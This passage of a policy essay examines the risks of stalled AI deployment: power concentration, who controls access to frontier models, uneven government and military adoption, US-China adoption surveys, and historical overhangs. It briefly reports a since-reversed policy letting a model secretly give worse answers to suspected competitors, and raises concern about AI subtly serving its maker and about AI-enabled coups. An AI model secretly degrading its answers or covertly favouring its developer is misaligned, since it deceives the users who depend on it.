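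The 18% figure covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The category also included an unfair distribution of benefits, which could harm people without anyone seizing power. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or something like a global collapse of democracy, so two experts who both answered 18% might have been thinking of completely different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad.

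The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some had volunteered, and they rated only the risks they felt they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They were specialists in AI risk and did not necessarily have a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research found that such specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The confidence interval shows uncertainty about the panel's average and would not correct an error that most of the panel shared.

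The panel's estimates are a good reason to take power concentration seriously, but they can't show whether withholding AI would make it more or less likely, because nobody asked the panel to compare a stall with wide deployment. One expert wrote that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it, which makes the problem hard to reverse by technical means alone. That concern applies whether companies sell their models or withhold them.

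### Who chooses the users?

Whoever controls a limited release decides who gets an advantage. Anthropic's choice of launch partners for Project Glasswing made sense for security, but many were already among the world's most powerful companies. JPMorganChase, for example, could look for flaws in its systems with a tool that a small bank could not get.

In June 2026, the US government let selected American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before everyone else and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. So access to a frontier model could depend on the approval of both a private company and the current administration.

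The essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* objects to companies having this role. It takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but argues that a few companies are deciding, in the name of safety, who can work with the best AI and what research they can do. Its main example is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to customers who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but the essay argues that the deeper problem was the company's assumption that it had the right to make the decision.

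The essay proposes a publicly and charitably funded research organisation where scientists could use frontier-scale computing without joining a private company. This would give researchers more access, and independent scientists might find faults that a developer had missed. It would not settle who should get a model that is dangerous to release widely. The organisation would also have a limited supply of chips, so someone there would have to choose between applicants.

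Leaving the choice to the government is risky, since heads of state are among the people Forethought considers most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. An administration could also give early access to its supporters and deny it to companies that had criticised it. Forethought proposes involving people with different interests, including independent auditors and legislators from every major party. They could see who had received a powerful model, and for what purpose, without all having to approve each user.

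A company could decide more fairly who gets access by publishing its criteria, explaining refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for versions of its models with fewer safeguards. This is more open than relying on an invitation, but Anthropic still decides which applications to accept.

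## What happens when governments and rival countries adopt AI at different speeds?

A stall rarely slows everyone equally. In the United States, AI companies and the armed forces have adopted AI faster than most of the civil agencies that would have to oversee them or respond to a disaster, which is dangerous. The evidence on which country is ahead is contradictory, but falling a year or two behind is probably less dangerous than a panicked attempt to catch up.

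The order in which institutions adopt AI matters, even if the total amount of adoption is the same, because some institutions exist to keep others in check. Suppose traders learn to manipulate markets with AI a year before the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has tools to detect it. Fraud could then be easy for that year. If the commission adopts AI first, it can learn what such fraud looks like before it becomes common.

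### The government adoption gap

Vaintrob (2025) argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government was falling behind private companies and that the gap would probably widen. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. Federal agencies have old computer systems and sensitive data, and their staff gain little by trying something new but can get into trouble if it fails. Even a constant delay puts agencies further behind as AI progress speeds up. An agency that is always two years behind misses twice as much progress if AI improves twice as fast.

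The most direct danger is a weak response to an emergency. During a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the government's cybersecurity agency might have to check thousands of systems for flaws within days. AI could help, but only if the agency had already bought it, trained its staff and connected it to the right data. Vaintrob stresses that this preparation takes time even when the purchase is quick.

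A government that doesn't understand AI will also struggle to oversee the companies that sell it. It may overpay, become dependent on a single supplier, or rely on a system subtly designed to serve its maker's interests. Companies could also use AI to lobby more effectively. Within the government, power could shift, even if nobody planned it, towards agencies that can take on more work because they have AI.

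Finally, governments that delay adopting AI may end up rushing it later. After a conspicuous failure, an agency might have to automate in weeks what it had put off for years, with little time for testing. By then the AI would probably be more capable, and more dangerous to use without careful checks. If fewer companies sold it, the government would also have less bargaining power.

### The case against hurrying now

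Vaintrob takes the dangers of hasty adoption just as seriously. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could change how the systems behave or use them to access private data. An agency that has automated its most important work may be reluctant to punish the company that supplies the software. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict. Foreign governments might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Government contracts would also give AI companies more money to develop stronger models.

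Vaintrob therefore rejects a general policy of speeding up or slowing down, and favours measures that make adoption both easier and safer, such as hiring technical staff and organising government data. Vaintrob would help the agencies that handle AI risks first, and would keep safeguards few and easy to follow, because agencies tend to drop burdensome ones in a crisis. This is sensible advice, but it assumes that agencies can tell risky uses from harmless ones and will take more care with the risky ones, and their record on this so far is poor.

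### Slow and hasty at once

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. The count is rough because some agencies included ordinary statistical software, and clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the growth. Among uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage.

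A few large agencies account for most reported AI uses. Agencies with at least 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at those with fewer than 1,000 employees. The large agencies' share of all reported uses rose from 69% to 76% in a year.

A shortage of staff with AI skills is one obstacle to government adoption. Since 2016, only about 3% of the government's advertisements for technical jobs have explicitly mentioned AI skills. The government hired more AI specialists in 2024, but many were still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting the workforce in 2025. Brookings could not establish how many left.

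Budgeting also slows adoption. Agencies start planning their budgets about a year and a half before a fiscal year begins, so planning for the year that started in October 2026 began around April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's staff first used Mythos. Collecting feedback from the public can require an approval that takes six to nine months. By the time a pilot is ready to expand, a much better model may have replaced the one the agency tested.

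The same agencies can also be careless. They classified 445 of their AI uses in 2025 as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. Agencies have to report how they test and monitor these systems and how people can appeal the decisions. Some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation. An agency may have done the tests and failed to report them, but outsiders can't tell.

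Brookings also found some support for Vaintrob's concern about dependence on suppliers. Among projects for which agencies disclosed the developer, contractors helped build about half of those still in development but 72% of those in full use. Agencies may be able to build a prototype themselves but then need a company to make it work on a large scale.

### The armed forces went first

These figures exclude the Department of Defense, the government's most enthusiastic adopter, because it does not have to report its uses. Vaintrob put its share of federal AI contracts at 70–90%, although it has historically accounted for less than half of federal spending on information technology. According to press reports that Brookings cites, the department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

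The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic shows that the two depended on each other. The company could restrict a model that the military already relied on, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, including xAI. The public learned of this only because the two sides argued in the open.

A stall caused by public opposition would probably make the imbalance worse. Voters who distrust AI can pressure a benefits office to stop using it, but they have little influence over classified military projects. The government could end up with advanced AI for fighting wars and very little for testing new models or responding to an outbreak.

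### Does power follow invention or use?

Differences between countries could matter even more. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain power less by inventing a general-purpose technology than by spreading it through their economies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and is useful in most industries. The older theory is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries.

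Ding's explanation centres on ordinary engineers. A few inventors can create a technology, but thousands of businesses need engineers who can adapt it to their own work. He calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". It included evening lectures at mechanics' institutes in Britain's industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age.

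Japan is one of his main cases. In the 1980s, Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics, and under the older theory Japan should have gone on to overtake the United States. It didn't. Computers spread more widely and quickly through American businesses, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, found Ding's theory persuasive as history but raised several problems. David Kang thought Japan had been too small to catch up, and that its failure to reform its economy explained more than computers did. Ding answered that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its whole economy about 71%. These figures don't fit together well, because Japan had about half as many people as the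 United States, so at 85% per person its economy would have been only about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects how expensive the yen was. Kang's point about size is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests, although size can't explain why computers spread faster in the United States.

Daniel Drezner objected that it is hard to identify a general-purpose technology before it has transformed the economy, and that the benefits take so long to arrive that few politicians would plan for them. He also thought the theory ignored politics, since people who lose when a technology spreads may try to stop it. That is a serious omission for anyone studying stalls. Ding agreed that the politics needed more research, and suggested that one difficulty is that wide adoption spreads its benefits thinly across many groups, while support for a single industry has obvious winners.

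In an interview published by the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book explains only how technology contributed to Britain's economic lead and is not a complete account of why Britain became a great power.

If he is right about AI, a country could build the best models in the world and still lose ground because its hospitals, factories and offices don't use them. He expected the United States to do well because it had more people with the relevant skills spread across its economy. He also thought its leaders worried too much about keeping inventions away from China.

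### Who is ahead, the United States or China?

Neither the United States nor China has stalled in adopting AI, and which one uses it more depends on whom researchers ask. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys, conducted for the software company SAS, by the consultancy McKinsey, and by Microsoft.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
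| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 65% | 83% |
| Respondents who use AI at all (McKinsey, 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Respondents who use AI regularly for work (McKinsey, 2025) | 15% (North America) | 25% (Greater China) |
| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft, 2025) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

Even by Microsoft's figures, China has about 150 million users and the United States 58 million, because China has so many more people. For the same reason, China has about five times as many factory robots as the United States but only slightly more per person.

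More recent surveys are inconclusive. IT之家's *微软报告* (2026) reports that Microsoft's estimate for the United States had risen to 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026, ranking it 21st worldwide. The United States leads in building AI, so this is roughly the pattern that worries Ding's readers. But Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own platforms, and they are less certain for parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

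Chinese surveys show much higher use. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 97.5% of professionals in a survey co-run by the recruitment site Zhaopin used AI at least once a week, up from about 78% in 2025. Microsoft's 2025 figure for all working-age Chinese people was about a fifth of that. Office workers who use a recruitment site are not typical of a country with hundreds of millions of farmers and manual workers.

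American figures vary almost as much. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share of US businesses using AI at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. Unlike the Census Bureau's sample, Ramp's is not nationally representative.

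Using AI also does not guarantee benefiting from it. In a survey of 205 executives in China, almost half said their returns from AI had fallen short of expectations (Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*).

The two countries differ more clearly in where they use AI. In a RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, reproduced in Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms and Found* (2026), American companies were more concentrated in software, healthcare, science and cybersecurity, and Chinese ones in robotics, vehicles, manufacturing and energy. Chinese companies also made about 90% of the humanoid robots shipped in 2025, according to ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026). A stall could therefore affect the two economies very differently. Restrictions on chatbots and coding agents would hurt American companies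 more, while a serious accident with factory robots would matter more in China.

CSIS doubts that China has an advantage in spreading AI because Chinese companies have been slow to adopt cloud computing, which makes it harder to install and update AI across a business. That is reasonable, but the evidence is too weak to show that either country is ahead.

### Would a stall in one country lead to conflict?

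Much of the economic danger from a stall would develop slowly. Under Ding's theory, a general-purpose technology takes decades to change the balance of power, so a country that adopted AI two years late would have time to recover. Drezner saw this long delay as a weakness of the theory because it makes the theory hard for politicians to use, but the delay also gives them a reason not to panic.

Military advantages could appear much sooner. A country needs AI in only a few specialised units, not in every factory, to carry out better cyberattacks. A government that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might rush out its own untested systems, or even attack while it still thought it could win.

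A stall's effect on rival countries depends on its cause. If American customers rejected AI, Chinese officials could see that in company accounts and falling sales. If American companies withheld their best models but kept using them internally, those officials would have to guess what the models could do and whether the American military had them. They might well assume the worst, so a release stall in one country could encourage a race even if its purpose was to make AI safer.

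Beliefs about who is ahead in AI can intensify a race even when they are wrong. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, a larger share than those who thought the United States was. The strongest models come from American companies. If American adoption stalled while people believed China was ahead, a president might easily win support for a crash programme.

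If American companies stopped releasing new models during a stall, more foreign customers would probably choose Chinese ones, which would pressure American officials to end the stall early. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes American and Chinese companies competing for adoption abroad, with the Chinese developer DeepSeek gaining ground in Africa.

If Ding is right that national power depends on using AI well, a government has less reason to rush to build the most powerful model or to fear that a rival will build it first. That could make a race less dangerous, but it also gives governments more reason to rush adoption. And the theory may not hold for AI. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is unique in replacing workers so quickly that it could drive its own spread. If the leading model could also build its successors, a short lead in invention might matter far more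 than it did with electricity.

The two economies also depend on each other. Airbnb uses a Chinese open-weight model for customer service, and 286 Chinese companies have listed shares in the United States. This gives both governments a reason to avoid a complete break, though it would not reassure military leaders worried about cyberattacks.

A stall in one country seems most likely to increase the risk of conflict if its armed forces keep using AI in secret, or if its government later rushes to catch up. Nobody has tested this, since no country has yet stalled while its rival went ahead with deployment.

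### Has unused capability ever been released all at once?

An overhang would make a late rush worse. If AI keeps improving for five years while hospitals, agencies and companies can't use it, they might all adopt five years of progress at the same time. Narayanan similarly argues that attempts to stop AI from spreading make shocks "much more sudden when they do occur".

Researchers usually discuss a related overhang, in which a pause stops developers from training better models while chips keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can train much larger models at once. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents. He looked for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, then a burst of catch-up growth because something the technology depended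 on had improved during the pause.

He found only one case that came close, the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a small improvement in 1947, there was little more until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines by then, but these were mostly reserved for military aircraft until the late 1950s. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to the level the old trend predicted. Heninger notes that hardly anyone was spending money on such cars. If they had been valuable, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

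He also considered Prohibition, the US ban on alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved greatly during those years, so alcohol could have become much cheaper once the ban ended. He couldn't find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it.

Heninger suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave strict rules behind. For instance, biologists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974 and resumed them under tight guidelines the following year. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, who may not come back. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too, as AI chips probably would.

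This is good evidence against assuming that AI *development* would leap forward after a pause. It is weaker evidence about a deployment stall, because Heninger mostly studied how good or cheap a technology was, not how many people used it. Investors who leave during a stall can slow work on the next model, but their leaving doesn't remove the existing one.

ChatGPT's "thinking" models were a small example of a deployment overhang because they were little used. When GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, one software change gave hundreds of millions of people access to an existing capability.

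Most adoption can't happen suddenly. A hospital that has ignored AI for five years still has to train its doctors, and if developers built few data centres during the stall, there wouldn't be enough chips for everyone to start at once. A sudden rush is most likely where the software is already installed, or where a crisis leads officials to waive the approvals that had delayed adoption. This makes Vaintrob's concern about governments more convincing than a general fear of overhang.

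### Two ways to adopt the same system

Suppose a benefits agency has 50 offices that each decide 1,000 claims a month. It buys an AI system that wrongly rejects 2% of claims because of a fault. Rejected applicants have to appeal, so the agency takes six months to discover the fault.

If the agency starts with two offices, the system wrongly rejects 240 claims before the agency can fix it. If a crisis forces the agency to start in all 50 offices at once, the same fault in the same software causes 6,000 wrongful rejections. Starting with two offices also leaves the other 48 with staff who still know how to decide claims by hand, so the agency can switch the system off without stopping payments.

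The gradual approach has drawbacks. If the old process wrongly rejected 5% of claims, even the faulty system would be an improvement, and using it in only two offices would leave thousands more people without their money than using it everywhere. A trial is also less informative if the agency replaces the model before the wider rollout, because the new model may have different faults.

### Can late adopters learn from other people's mistakes?

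A government that waits can copy what worked elsewhere and learn from what failed. Brookings mentions highly publicised failures of automation in the Netherlands and Australia. Dutch officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal helped bring down the government. Australia's Robodebt system used crude income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing. Neither mistake required advanced AI, and an agency that automates benefits now can avoid both.

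Copying works especially well within one government. If a large agency has checked that an AI product is secure, a small agency with no AI specialists can use the same product under the same contract. Brookings recommends that agencies share more in this way, including their failures. It is therefore not a problem that small agencies are a year or two behind, as long as the large ones publish what they learn.

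But if every agency waits for tested practice, as would happen in a general stall, there will be none to copy. Armies rarely publish their mistakes, so a country that adopts military AI late can learn less from others. Skills are also harder to copy than software. Ding's emphasis on training may help explain why poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner but still fall behind in how much they use them.

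A late adopter also needs time to study what others did, which an agency won't have in a crisis. Vaintrob suggests preparing tools that specialists have already tested and teams of outside AI experts whom the government could bring in quickly under existing rules for temporary staff. This would be much cheaper than adopting AI everywhere, and it could be ready even if the rest of the government remained years behind.
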